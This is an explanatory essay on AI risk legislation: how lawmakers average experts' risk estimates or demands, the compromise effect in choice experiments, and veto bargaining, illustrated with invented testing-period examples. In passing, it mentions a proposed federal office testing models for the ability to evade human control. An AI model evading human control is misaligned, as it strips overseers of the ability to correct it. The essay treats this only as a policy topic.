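# How splitting the difference between opposing experts shapes AI risk legislation

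## What does splitting the difference between experts mean?

Splitting the difference means settling a disagreement at a point between two positions, or, in the strict sense, exactly halfway. People often do this with prices and wages, but it is harder with laws on artificial intelligence (AI) because the two sides disagree about facts as well as about what they want. Safety advocates think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and they want binding rules for the companies that train them. Many of those companies and their investors think the danger is smaller or binding rules are premature, and they want lighter rules. A law between these positions may look fair, but whether it fits the danger depends first on what the lawmakers split the difference on.

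Suppose a legislator is writing a bill on how long outsiders must test a new AI model before its developer may release it. Two experts advise her. Ruiz, who works for a safety group, puts the chance that an untested model causes a catastrophe at 10% and asks for 180 days of testing. Holm, who works for a developers' association, puts the chance at 0.1% and asks for no testing. Both think that every 27 days of testing halves the remaining risk, and that testing should stop once the risk reaches 0.1%, because another day would no longer be worth it. Holm thinks the risk is already that low. Ruiz thinks it must fall a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven halvings, or about 180 days.

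The legislator might average the experts' beliefs. The mean of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%, roughly half of Ruiz's figure, so she needs one halving fewer than he does and should require about 153 days. She might instead average their demands, which gives 90 days. Or she might pick the 30-day option because it is the middle one of the drafts on her desk, which happen to require 0, 30 and 180 days.

She could call any of these a compromise between the experts, but they use the experts very differently. If she averages beliefs, she uses only what Ruiz and Holm know about the risk and works out the policy herself. If she averages demands, she also includes their other reasons for making them, such as the cost to Holm's members, and she rewards exaggeration. Ruiz could add about 27 days to the first answer by doubling his stated probability, but 90 days to the second by doubling his demand. The middle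 option depends on whoever wrote the drafts. If a 120-day draft replaced the 30-day one, the middle option would move by 90 days even though neither expert had changed position.

Experts' beliefs can also be averaged in more than one way. Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated formula, such as the ordinary mean. Another option is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is 1%, and a 1% risk would require 90 days of testing, the midpoint of the two demands. The results match because testing is assumed to halve the risk at a steady rate, and under most other assumptions they would not. Still, a legislator who averages demands may have chosen a pooling formula without knowing it.

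### Tail risk and expected loss

The ordinary mean came out so close to Ruiz because an unlikely disaster can dominate the expected loss if it is large enough. The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost a country $2 billion, and there is also a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected losses are $2 billion and $10 billion. The catastrophe makes up five sixths of the total, even though there is a 99% chance that it never happens and a law against it looks like wasted effort. An unlikely but very large harm like this is called a tail risk.

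For the same $1 trillion catastrophe, Ruiz expects a loss of $100 billion and Holm expects $1 billion. The mean is $50.5 billion, about half of Ruiz's figure and about fifty times Holm's. Holm can fairly object that the more frightened expert nearly determines the result, and that neither expert can point to a record of past catastrophes that would show whose probability is better. Ruiz can reply that expected loss treats a certain loss of $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal, although a country that could absorb the first might not recover from the second.

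### The two poles in AI legislation

Real legislators work through procedures that the invented legislator could ignore. Members amend a bill by voting to change its text before it passes. A governor or president vetoes a bill by refusing to approve it, and the bill then fails unless the legislature overrides the veto, usually by a two-thirds vote. Congress preempts state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them on the same subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts how Congress has had to decide whether to preempt state laws on technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food. One of Congress's main aims seems to have been to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry.

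Lawmakers are deciding between two opposing positions, or poles, which are now divided over preemption. At the advocates' pole, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for enforceable safety standards written by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed with stricter rules. They called this a minimum, and others want far more. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says its researchers would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a slowdown agreement with China. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go as far as permanently banning superintelligence, AI far more capable than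 people, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) summarizes the developers' side in the title of its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Under a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, fraud committed with AI would remain illegal and states would keep policing harmful uses, while Congress took the lead on how companies develop models. Makers of powerful models would disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports. A federal office might test for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, but the firm proposes no power to block a release. Trade groups also object to liability because developers often cannot control how third parties use their models, and the threat of lawsuits could discourage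 them from releasing models freely, according to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the developers' side and whose donors include a16z and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, planned advertisements for federal rules in place of differing state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

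Many people fit neither description. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, ask for regulation themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's proposals but finds the whole too weak. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the chief executives were pressing for regulation faster than Washington would supply it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Positions also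 change. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Amodei then thought a California safety bill came too early.

Other groups are arguing about something else. Researchers concerned with harms AI is already causing want firm bans on the worst abuses and proof before release that a system works as intended. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that a federal law with mild disclosure duties could do damage if it also barred states from requiring more. Open-source groups, which publish models for anyone to use and modify, have a different concern. Yacine Jernite of the open-source platform Hugging Face told Goldman that he shared the California bill's aim of making developers accountable, but that its drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers. Jernite would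 be hard to place anywhere between a16z and ARI, because his disagreement is about whom the rules cover, and a stricter or looser version of the same bill would not settle it.

### The position index

Where a provision does lie on a single scale, simple arithmetic shows where the law landed:

position index = (outcome − developers' position) ÷ (advocates' position − developers' position)

An index of 0 means the developers got what they asked for, 1 means the advocates did, and 0.5 is the midpoint. In the invented case, 30 days of testing scores 0.17, 90 days scores 0.5 and 153 days scores 0.85. The formula also works when the stricter number is smaller. If developers want a 30-day deadline for reporting an accident, advocates want 2 days, and the law sets 9, the index is (9 − 30) ÷ (2 − 30), or 0.75.

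Political scientists have used a measure similar to the position index for some time. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) distinguishes three ways to study lobbying: tracing the process step by step, asking which groups people consider influential, and checking how far each group got what it wanted. The position index is of the third kind. The best model for it is *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall 2015), which draws on interviews with European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals containing 112 disputed issues. For each issue, the official put the two most divergent groups at 0 and 100, then placed the other groups and the final law on the same line. On tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no tightening of the existing limits, and environmental groups wanted a maximum of 71 decibels for all passenger-car tyres. The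 law set limits from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, which the official judged to be three quarters of the way to the environmental side. The official had to use judgement even though noise is measurable, because subtracting decibels doesn't give that figure and the law's lowest limit is stricter than the one the environmental groups wanted.

The median outcome in that study was 50, exactly in the middle. This doesn't prove that European lawmakers split differences, because the median could also be 50 if each side won half the issues outright. An outcome in the middle also didn't benefit both sides equally. Dür and colleagues looked at what would have happened with no new law, which they call the reversion point, and for the median issue that was 0, the end of the scale with least regulation. A law at 50 therefore moved policy a long way towards what citizen groups wanted,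 and often away from what businesses had been content with. Measured from the reversion point, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups won and 44% lost. In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) confirm that judgments about who succeeded depend on whether the analyst counts the reversion point.

If an AI bill is vetoed, everyone returns to the reversion point, so a developer who expects a veto has little reason to meet the advocates halfway. Where a state already has a strict law, the reversion point is well above 0, so a mild federal law that preempts it could score 0.3 on the index and still leave the state's residents with weaker rules than before. The index also doesn't show why a law landed where it did. A law may land near a group's position by luck, as Dür and colleagues concede about their own measure, and it may score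 0.5 without any lawmaker having averaged the two positions.

Many provisions have no midpoint. A bill either protects whistleblowers or doesn't, and either lets injured people sue or doesn't, so each of these provisions can score only 0 or 1. Averaging these scores over a whole bill can suggest a compromise that never happened. If a bill has four provisions, and the advocates win two outright and the developers win the other two, its average is 0.5 even though no provision was a compromise. The average is even more misleading if the advocates won mandatory audits while the developers won a minor formatting rule, because it counts both equally. Scoring each provision separately is safer, but a rule can fall halfway between two proposals and still be weak if both proposals were weak. The score shows only where the rule fell between the two demands, not its stringency, meaning how much it requires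 on a scale from nothing to the strictest rule available.

The score probably depends most on which draft the analyst uses. Ninety days of testing scores 0.5 if the advocates' position is 180 days, 0.25 if the analyst uses an earlier draft that required 360, and 0.9 if the advocates had already come down to 100 before the final vote. Actual positions on AI legislation raise the same problem. A federal law that granted everything in ARI's letter would score 1 against that letter and much less against a ban on superintelligence. A law containing only the disclosures that a16z proposes would score about 0 if the firm represents developers, and below 0 if Amodei does.

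## Why do people tend to choose the middle option?

People choose an option more often when it is the middle one on offer. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied this tendency, called the compromise effect, since the 1980s. A legislator shows it by picking the 30-day draft because it lies between the other two. To test for the effect, researchers offer one group two options, each better than the other in one respect, such as a cheap camera and a better but more expensive one. They offer another group the same two cameras plus a third that is better and more expensive still. The second camera is now the middle option, and people in this group choose it over the cheap one more often than the first group did, although neither camera has changed.

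Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked students to choose between Minolta cameras, using pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. Of the 106 people who chose between a $169.99 camera and a $239.99 one, half picked each. Another 115 were also offered a $469.99 camera. In that group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Adding the top model reduced the cheapest camera's share, although one might expect it to draw buyers mainly from the middle camera, which was more like it.

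The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. The middle camera's share of all choices rose by only 7 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Its share among people who chose one of the original two cameras rose from 50% to 72%, which is very unlikely to be chance. The difference matters in a legislature because a moderate draft could do much better against the weakest draft and still fall short of a majority.

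A third option can make the middle one more popular even when nobody can choose it. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked students to choose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and the other lasting 14 hours with a 4% chance. The 14-hour battery got 43% of the choices. When the questionnaire also described a 16-hour battery that had a 6% chance of corrosion but couldn't be chosen, the 14-hour battery's share was 60%. If legislators behave similarly, a bill with no chance of passing, such as Sanders's ban on superintelligence, might help a milder one by making it look moderate.

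### Possible causes

Simonson and Tversky explain the effect by loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They propose that people compare the options with each other and treat each relative disadvantage as a loss. Guthrie's *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* (2003), an article on how extra options mislead negotiators, reports that psychologists have found losses hurt at least twice as much as equal gains please.

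Suppose three drafts require 0, 90 and 180 days of testing, and each step up adds one unit of safety and one unit of cost. People compare each draft with every other and give disadvantages twice the weight of advantages. If only the 0-day and 90-day drafts are available, each scores 1 − 2 = −1, so they tie. When the 180-day draft is added, the 0-day draft is two units cheaper than the new one but two units less safe, which adds 2 − 4 = −2 and brings its total to −3. The 180-day draft also totals −3. The 90-day draft is only one unit away from each of the others, so it totals −2 and scores highest. If people weighed advantages and disadvantages equally, all three drafts would tie at zero.

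The argument assumes that people mind both kinds of disadvantage, but they often don't when one of them is a higher price. Simonson and Tversky offered about 40 people a $20 pair of binoculars that magnified 7 times or a $44 pair that magnified 17 times, and 55% chose the stronger pair. They offered a similar group the same two pairs plus one exactly halfway between them, which magnified 12 times and cost $32, and only 28% chose it. The share choosing the cheapest pair fell from 45% to 17%, while the share choosing the strongest stayed at 55%. When the middle pair cost $36, which made it a worse bargain, 71% chose the strongest pair. Adding an option can therefore move people towards an extreme, even when the new option lies between the existing ones.

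Simonson and Tversky speculate that this happens because buyers see quality as the goal and price as merely the means. Legislators who see safety as the goal and compliance costs as the price might respond to a moderate draft by abandoning the weakest one, while those who see innovation as the goal might abandon the strictest.

Some people may dislike making the trade-off that a middle option requires. *How altruistic alternatives reverse the compromise effect* describes five experiments on products with altruistic features, such as fair trade or a donation to charity. People had difficulty accepting trade-offs that involved these features, and the usual preference for the middle option could reverse. Protecting strangers from a catastrophe is arguably an altruistic feature of a law, so some legislators might find a moderate amount of protection harder to accept than either extreme.

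Another explanation is that people choose the middle option through rational inference rather than bias. A buyer may not know how good a camera she needs but may know that she is an average photographer. If she assumes that the shop stocks cameras for every kind of customer, the middle one is a sensible guess. *Extending Compromise Models* describes this inference and notes that researchers still dispute whether it or a bias produces the effect. Simonson and Tversky have some evidence against the inference explanation. In a second camera study, everyone looked over the same five cameras before choosing, so both groups knew what was on the market, and the effect remained. In a legislature, the inference would be sound only if the drafts covered the range of reasonable policies, and an interest group can supply a draft to stretch the range on offer.

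*Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) proposes that people give too much weight to the feature of an option that differs most, proportionally, from the average of the options they are comparing. Adding an option changes that average, so it can change whether the costs or the benefits of the other options stand out. These explanations are compatible, and the camera result alone can't distinguish between them.

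### Expecting to justify the choice

Simonson thought people who can't decide what they want choose the option they have the best reasons for, especially when others will judge them. This would apply strongly to elected officials. To test his idea, he promised some students that their choices would stay confidential and told others that classmates would evaluate their choices by name and might ask for reasons. In a pilot with 147 students, both groups showed the compromise effect, but it was significantly stronger among those who expected to be judged.

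The larger study that followed was less clear. Among 372 students at three universities, an option's share was on average about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, but expecting to be judged added only 2.6 points, which could have been chance. Simonson suspects that the warning about being judged made little impression at two of the universities. At his own, where students took it more seriously, the difference was statistically significant. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on one subgroup, and he claims only partial support for the idea.

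He also asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to each choice. The students expected an option to draw less criticism when it was in the middle, but they did not expect it to be easier to justify. When asked whom they would sooner criticize, 65 picked a person who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked a person who tends to choose them. Complaints about people who tend to choose the middle included "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity". A legislator might likewise avoid criticism by voting for 90 days of testing, even without being able to say why 90 is the right number.

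Simonson's argument also assumes that people don't know what their audience prefers, so choosing the middle option limits how far wrong they can be. A legislator has this reason to choose the middle when supporters disagree about AI, but not when voters, party and donors all want the same thing. However, a classroom exercise is a poor substitute for experiments on sitting politicians. The form of the options may also matter. *Context Effects without Context* (Chernev, 2005) found that the effect of having to justify a choice depends on whether the options have balanced attributes, such as equal ratings for quality and convenience.

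People seem to choose the middle option after careful thought rather than out of carelessness. Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud while they chose. Of the decisions that ended in the middle, 71% took more words than the median decision, compared with 32% of the others. Most people who chose the middle option gave its position as their reason. Simonson concludes that they weighed the trade-off first and used the middle to break the tie when they couldn't reach a clear preference. A legislator who has studied both experts' evidence and still can't tell who is right is in much the same position, so more study wouldn't necessarily stop her from splitting the difference.

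### How large and reliable is the effect?

Researchers have since repeated these experiments with many products. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect varied by up to three times its average size, depending on the experiment's design. It tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, when the products were not durable and when researchers compared choices from two options with choices from three. It tended to be stronger when the options differed in more respects, when some of the differences were not numerical, when the added option was of higher quality and when the product was practical. AI bills differ in many respects, few of them numerical, so the effect would probably be strong if people voted on bills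 the way they choose products.

The results may apply beyond students. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier analysis of 83 cases by the same researchers, found no significant difference between undergraduates and other groups. It also found that the effect did not depend on how far the extreme options lay from the middle. If that held for legislation, an advocate would gain nothing by making an extreme draft more extreme once it was extreme enough to put the preferred draft in the middle.

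The conclusion still depends on which measure researchers use. A later meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covers 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Adding an option reliably changed the original options' shares relative to each other, but only weakly raised the middle option's share of all choices. The camera experiment fits this pattern. In 2011, Neumann and colleagues did find that the middle option's share of all choices rose on average, but a rise was more likely when researchers compared two sets of three options than when they added a third option to a pair.

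Most of the early experiments asked about imaginary purchases. Herne (1999) used gambles for real money and still found the effect. *The (Un)compromise Effect* (Ekström, 2018) describes the first randomized test outside the laboratory, run with a Chicago hospital on 63,494 letters and emails asking for donations. Each listed some suggested amounts and left a blank for any other. The counts below are calculated from Ekström's percentages.

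| Suggested gifts | Letters | Donors | Gifts of exactly $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $50, $100 | 19,595 | 45 | 8 |
| $10, $50, $100, $250, $500 | 21,952 | 97 | 26 |
| $10, $500 | 21,947 | 99 | 27 |

The longer list made $100 the middle suggestion instead of the largest, and the proportion of recipients who gave that amount roughly tripled, from 0.04% to 0.12%. The most common gift rose from $50 to $100. People gave $100 just as often when the letter suggested only $10 and $500, so they seem to have worked out a middle amount themselves. The published version, Ekström (2020), attributes the change to the higher maximum rather than to the listed middle option.

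This evidence is weaker than the number of letters suggests, because only 61 people gave $100. Much of the increase also came from more people giving anything at all. Among those who gave, 18% chose $100 with the short list and 27% with the long one, a gap that could be due to chance with so few donors. The hospital also sent a larger share of the second and third versions in the autumn, when far more recipients gave $100, so the combined figures probably exaggerate the effect. But Ekström found the same pattern in spring and autumn separately, so timing probably doesn't explain all of it.

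### Legal decisions

Legal decisions are closer to lawmaking than buying a camera is. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on such decisions. They showed a compromise effect in how jurors grade crimes. They also showed a contrast effect, in which people evaluate an option more favourably when a similar but clearly worse one accompanies it.

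The experiment closest to a policy choice, as Guthrie describes it, tested contrast. Students imagined representing a professor who believed her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. The university offered either $45,000 and an admission of liability, or an affirmative action plan for her department with no money and no admission. The students split evenly between the two. A second group could also recommend a third offer, in which the university admitted liability and gave $35,000 to the professor's favourite charity. This was worse than the first offer, since she could take the $45,000, donate $35,000 herself and keep the rest. In this group, 74% recommended the $45,000 offer. Adding an irrelevant option shifted support from reforming the department to paying one person, but neither of the original offers was a compromise between the other two.

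Guthrie tested the compromise effect by asking law students to recommend land for a client who wanted to build student apartments. One plot was 7 miles from campus and cost $150,000, and another was 1 mile away and cost $250,000. The nearer plot won 55.6% of recommendations. When Guthrie added a plot half a mile away for $580,000, the $250,000 plot's share of all recommendations rose by more than 20 points, to 77.1%. The students were choosing on someone else's behalf, as legislators do. But contrast may account for some of the rise, because the new plot cost $330,000 more and was only half a mile closer, which makes the $250,000 plot look like a bargain as well as a compromise.

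Removing a middle option can matter as much as adding one. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options* recounts the Algiers Motel murder trial, in which the judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter. The jury acquitted the defendant, and many lawyers were convinced that the lack of a middle verdict was the reason. They were guessing about a single jury, but a legislature that must accept or reject a strict bill without amending it faces a similar choice.

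### Choosing the middle is not averaging experts

The camera buyers could see the price and features of every camera, and had to decide how much quality they wanted for their money. A legislator listening to Ruiz and Holm, by contrast, doesn't know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%. Nobody could infer her estimate of the risk from a vote for the middle draft, because she might believe Ruiz, believe Holm or have no view about the probability.

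Even people who make up their own middle amount are not necessarily averaging. Ekström's two suggestions were $10 and $500, and the most common gift was $100. The midpoint of the suggestions is $255, and their geometric mean is about $71. Ekström attributes the result to donors using the suggestions to judge what a normal gift would be, which is a different task from combining two estimates of the same fact.

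An experiment could distinguish legislators who average the experts' beliefs from those who prefer the middle draft by changing the experts' estimates and the drafts one at a time. Those who average should respond only to the estimates, and the others only to the drafts. Simonson and Tversky, Guthrie, and Ekström changed only the options.

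## Do legislators average experts, or only bargain with each other?

Legislators may treat compromise differently from students and shoppers, but researchers have run few experiments on sitting politicians. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (2023), Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an anonymous experiment, and 423 took part. Each politician saw how five citizens ranked three political foundations and decided which one should receive a €30 donation. The researchers called the foundations A, B and C so that politicians couldn't favour their own side. Each politician decided six cases, knowing there was a small chance the researchers would carry out one of the decisions.

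In one case, three citizens ranked A first and B second, and the other two ranked B first and A last. A majority vote would choose A, but about three quarters of the politicians chose B, which nobody ranked last. In another case, four citizens ranked A first, the fifth ranked it last, and all five ranked B second. A quarter of the politicians still chose B.

To measure this preference, the researchers gave a citizen's first choice 1 point, last choice 0 points and middle choice *s* points, and looked for the value of *s* that best matched each politician's decisions. In the four-to-one case, A gets 4 points and B gets 5*s*, so only a politician with an *s* above 0.8 would choose B. A value above 0.5 means the politician cares more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. This kind of points rule best described the decisions of 73% of the politicians, and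 82% of those had an *s* above 0.5. Members of centrist parties tended to have higher values than members of the parties furthest left and right.

Some politicians seem to have chosen the compromise even when, by their own estimates, another foundation was worth more to the group. On average, they estimated that a citizen would pay about €18 to send the donation to a first choice, €6 to send it to a second choice, and €1 to keep it from a last choice. At those values, A is worth about €71 to the group in the four-to-one case and B about €32. Politicians picked the compromise in 56% of decisions, but would have picked it in only 30% if they had always chosen the foundation with the highest total by their own estimates.

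This is good evidence that politicians like compromise, but they were not averaging experts. The citizens disagreed about what they wanted, so there was no fact to get right, and B did not lie halfway between A and C on any scale. The researchers also deliberately removed party and electoral pressure, because they wanted to learn what politicians think is right, not to predict how they vote. The University of Mannheim's *How Politicians Really Decide* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the politicians' approach as "safety-first". In a debate about AI, trying to avoid the worst outcome could lead a legislator who most fears a catastrophe to vote for the strictest bill, and one who most fears that small developers will close to vote against any bill.

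*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for four common anomalies in decision making: taking more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, continuing to invest in a failing programme, discounting the future, and favouring existing policy. It did not test for the compromise effect. Politicians were at least as prone as other citizens to the four anomalies. When asked whether to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had returned less than promised, for example, 84% of politicians agreed, compared with 71% of citizens.

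The experiment on existing policy matters most for AI bills. Politicians chose between a plan with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and a plan with 5% of each, and the researchers randomly described one plan as current policy. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, 67% of the 377 politicians chose whichever plan was described as current, compared with the roughly 50% expected without any bias. The experiment offered no middle option. But in a state without an AI law, the same habit would pull legislators towards having no law rather than towards the midpoint.

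The researchers also varied how accountable politicians expected to be for their choices. In the loan experiment, some read that an election was a month away and reporters were asking for their position. This made no significant difference to their answers, and neither did similar prompts in the experiments on losses and existing policy. Simonson's idea that people choose the middle when others will judge them may therefore apply less to politicians, perhaps because they always expect to be judged. But these experiments, unlike Simonson's, did not offer a middle option.

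### Refusing half a loaf

Some politicians reject deals that would give them part of what they want. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, in *Rejecting Compromise*, call a proposal a half-loaf compromise if it moves policy closer to a legislator's preferred outcome but not all the way. A legislator who wants a tobacco tax of $2 a pack might vote against raising it from $1 to $1.50. In surveys of US state legislators and city officials, 13% to 23% rejected half-loaf compromises.

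Anderson and colleagues attribute this mainly to fear of primary voters. Most primary voters in their experiments rewarded compromise, but about a third opposed the deal on offer and would punish a legislator for supporting it. State legislators said they would be more likely to compromise in a private meeting than in a public one. In *Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.*, Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler (2025) mention another possible reason: a modest deal today could prevent a more sweeping one later. A legislator who wants strict AI rules could reasonably worry about this if a mild federal law would also preempt state laws.

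Legislators who refuse a compromise can end up with less than it offered. In 2000, Congress considered a bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of canyons in Utah, by closing it to oil and gas exploration and shutting some vehicle trails. Members who wanted more protection won an amendment banning off-highway vehicles from parts of the area, and the sponsor then withdrew the bill. According to Anderson and colleagues, the Swell had far weaker protection for almost twenty years than the original bill would have provided.

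Still, most officials in the surveys behaved as simple theories of bargaining assume. They preferred any proposal that improved on the status quo, even if it gave them only part of what they wanted.

### What do officials do with expert evidence?

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers how likely they thought various amounts of global warming were by 2100 (*COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*). They then showed the policymakers the range of forecasts from major climate models for a particular path of emissions, and asked for new estimates based on that path. About 61% moved towards the forecasts, 19% adopted them almost exactly and 18% did not move. On the whole, the policymakers' new estimates stayed closer to their old ones than to the forecasts. Business students who started with similar beliefs moved further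 towards the forecasts.

Some of this caution may have been reasonable. The first question let policymakers make their own assumptions about emissions after 2030, so their two answers were estimates of slightly different things. But the result suggests that an official doesn't simply replace her own view with the experts'. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, then hears Ruiz's 10% and Holm's 0.1%. If she gives their mean of 5.05% a weight of 40% and her own view 60%, she ends up at about 2.6%, roughly half the experts' average.

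Officials also seem to notice how good the evidence is. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected US local officials, in which strong evidence for a policy raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors changed their beliefs in response to research and valued larger studies more. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that US state and local policymakers moved towards established expert findings whether or not the findings suited their party.

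In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers responded more to good news about development programmes than to bad news, and paid relatively little attention to how uncertain the results were. An experiment with 954 Danish politicians found that they resisted evidence that contradicted their beliefs, according to PoliSciData's *Politicians Resist Evidence That Disagrees With Their Beliefs*.

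None of these studies directly tests whether officials average expert estimates. A direct test would have to give officials two conflicting expert estimates of the same quantity and record what estimate they settled on. The climate policymakers saw a range of forecasts rather than estimates from two opposing camps, and most of the other experiments measured how officials respond to research findings, not how they choose between rival experts.

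A laboratory experiment comes closer, though without real legislators. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017), one participant played a legislature's deciding voter and two others played its expert advisers. The voter's best policy was a random number between 0 and 1 that only the advisers knew. One adviser wanted a policy somewhat above that number, and the other wanted one the same distance below it. Both made recommendations, and the voter then chose a policy.

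The advisers exaggerated in their own favour, and the voters tended to average what they heard. This was sensible because the advisers had equal and opposite reasons to mislead. If the right answer is 0.6 and the advisers recommend 0.8 and 0.4, the average is correct. A real legislator cannot be sure the same is true of Ruiz and Holm, since one may be exaggerating and the other not.

When the recommendations conflicted, voters also tended to "freeze" and ignore both advisers. Partly for this reason, voters with two advisers did no better, on average, than voters with one. A voter who knows only that the answer is between 0 and 1 does best by choosing 0.5, so even a policy exactly in the middle could come from someone who ignored both advisers.

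### How can a middling law arise without averaging?

Majority voting can produce a compromise even when nobody intends one. Suppose the five members of a committee prefer testing periods of 0, 30, 90, 120 and 180 days, and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to their own preference. A 90-day bill beats a 120-day bill by three votes to two, because the members who want 0, 30 and 90 days support it. It also beats a 30-day bill, with the votes of the members who want 90, 120 and 180 days, and it would beat any other alternative. The member in the middle, called the median voter, gets her preferred period even if she has never thought about splitting the difference.

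The median preference is 90 days, while the mean of the five preferences is 84. If the strictest member decided that 360 days were necessary, the mean would rise to 120, but 90 days would still win every vote. However, the median voter might have reached her figure by averaging Ruiz's and Holm's beliefs, so the theory explains whose preference wins but not how she formed it.

Legislators can also trade votes across issues. Those who care most about audits might accept weak penalties in return for strong audits, while their opponents do the reverse, so the law as a whole looks moderate. Voters may dislike such deals somewhat. Hopkins and colleagues surveyed 5,250 people in the United States about trades between liberal and conservative policies. Respondents supported 47% of the trades, less than the popularity of the separate policies would suggest.

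A governor's veto power can lead to a moderate law even when most legislators want a strict one. On a scale of possible laws, let 0 be no law and 1 be the sponsor's ideal bill, which is 180 days of testing if the sponsor agrees with Ruiz. The governor's ideal is 0.2, or 36 days. Suppose she judges a bill only by its distance from her ideal, the sponsor knows that ideal, and the legislature can't override a veto.

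Having no law would leave the governor 0.2 below her ideal, so she would accept a bill that overshoots it by up to 0.2. At 0.4, or 72 days, she is indifferent between signing the bill and having no law, and she vetoes anything higher. The sponsor would like 1, but she would veto that and leave him with 0, so he sends her a bill at 0.4 and she signs it.

If developers wanted no law, the result has a position index of 0.4 and looks like a compromise between experts, although neither politician needed to consult an expert. If the governor's ideal had been 0.25, the same reasoning would have put the law at 0.5, the midpoint.

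The strictest bill the governor will accept is twice her ideal minus the reversion point, which is 0 when there is no law yet. If a weaker rule already exists at 0.1, a veto leaves her only 0.1 from her ideal, so the most she will accept is 0.3 instead of 0.4. The existing rule makes the new law weaker because she has less to gain from signing it.

The result also depends on the procedure. If enough legislators to override a veto would accept a bill at 0.6, the sponsor can get 0.6 whatever the governor thinks. If instead the governor writes the final text and the sponsor can only accept or reject it, she can offer 0.2, which he prefers to nothing. But if the sponsor's primary voters would punish him for accepting anything below 0.3, and the governor knows it, she would do better to offer 0.3 than to end up with no law. Refusing a weak compromise can therefore win a better one, as long as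 the other side believes the threat and prefers the better offer to no deal.

### A test that separates averaging from bargaining

Suppose the advocates double their demand from 1 to 2 (360 days of testing) without new evidence of danger, and the sponsor adopts the new demand as his ideal. If legislators average the two sides' demands, the law moves from 0.5 to 1. If the governor's veto determines the outcome, the law stays at 0.4, because she is no more willing to sign a strict bill than before. Other changes can also distinguish averaging from bargaining.

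| What changes | Law if legislators average demands | Law under veto bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advocates raise their demand from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The governor's ideal falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A rule at 0.1 remains if the bill fails | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The test requires measuring the law itself, for example in days of testing, because a larger demand lowers the position index even if the law doesn't change.

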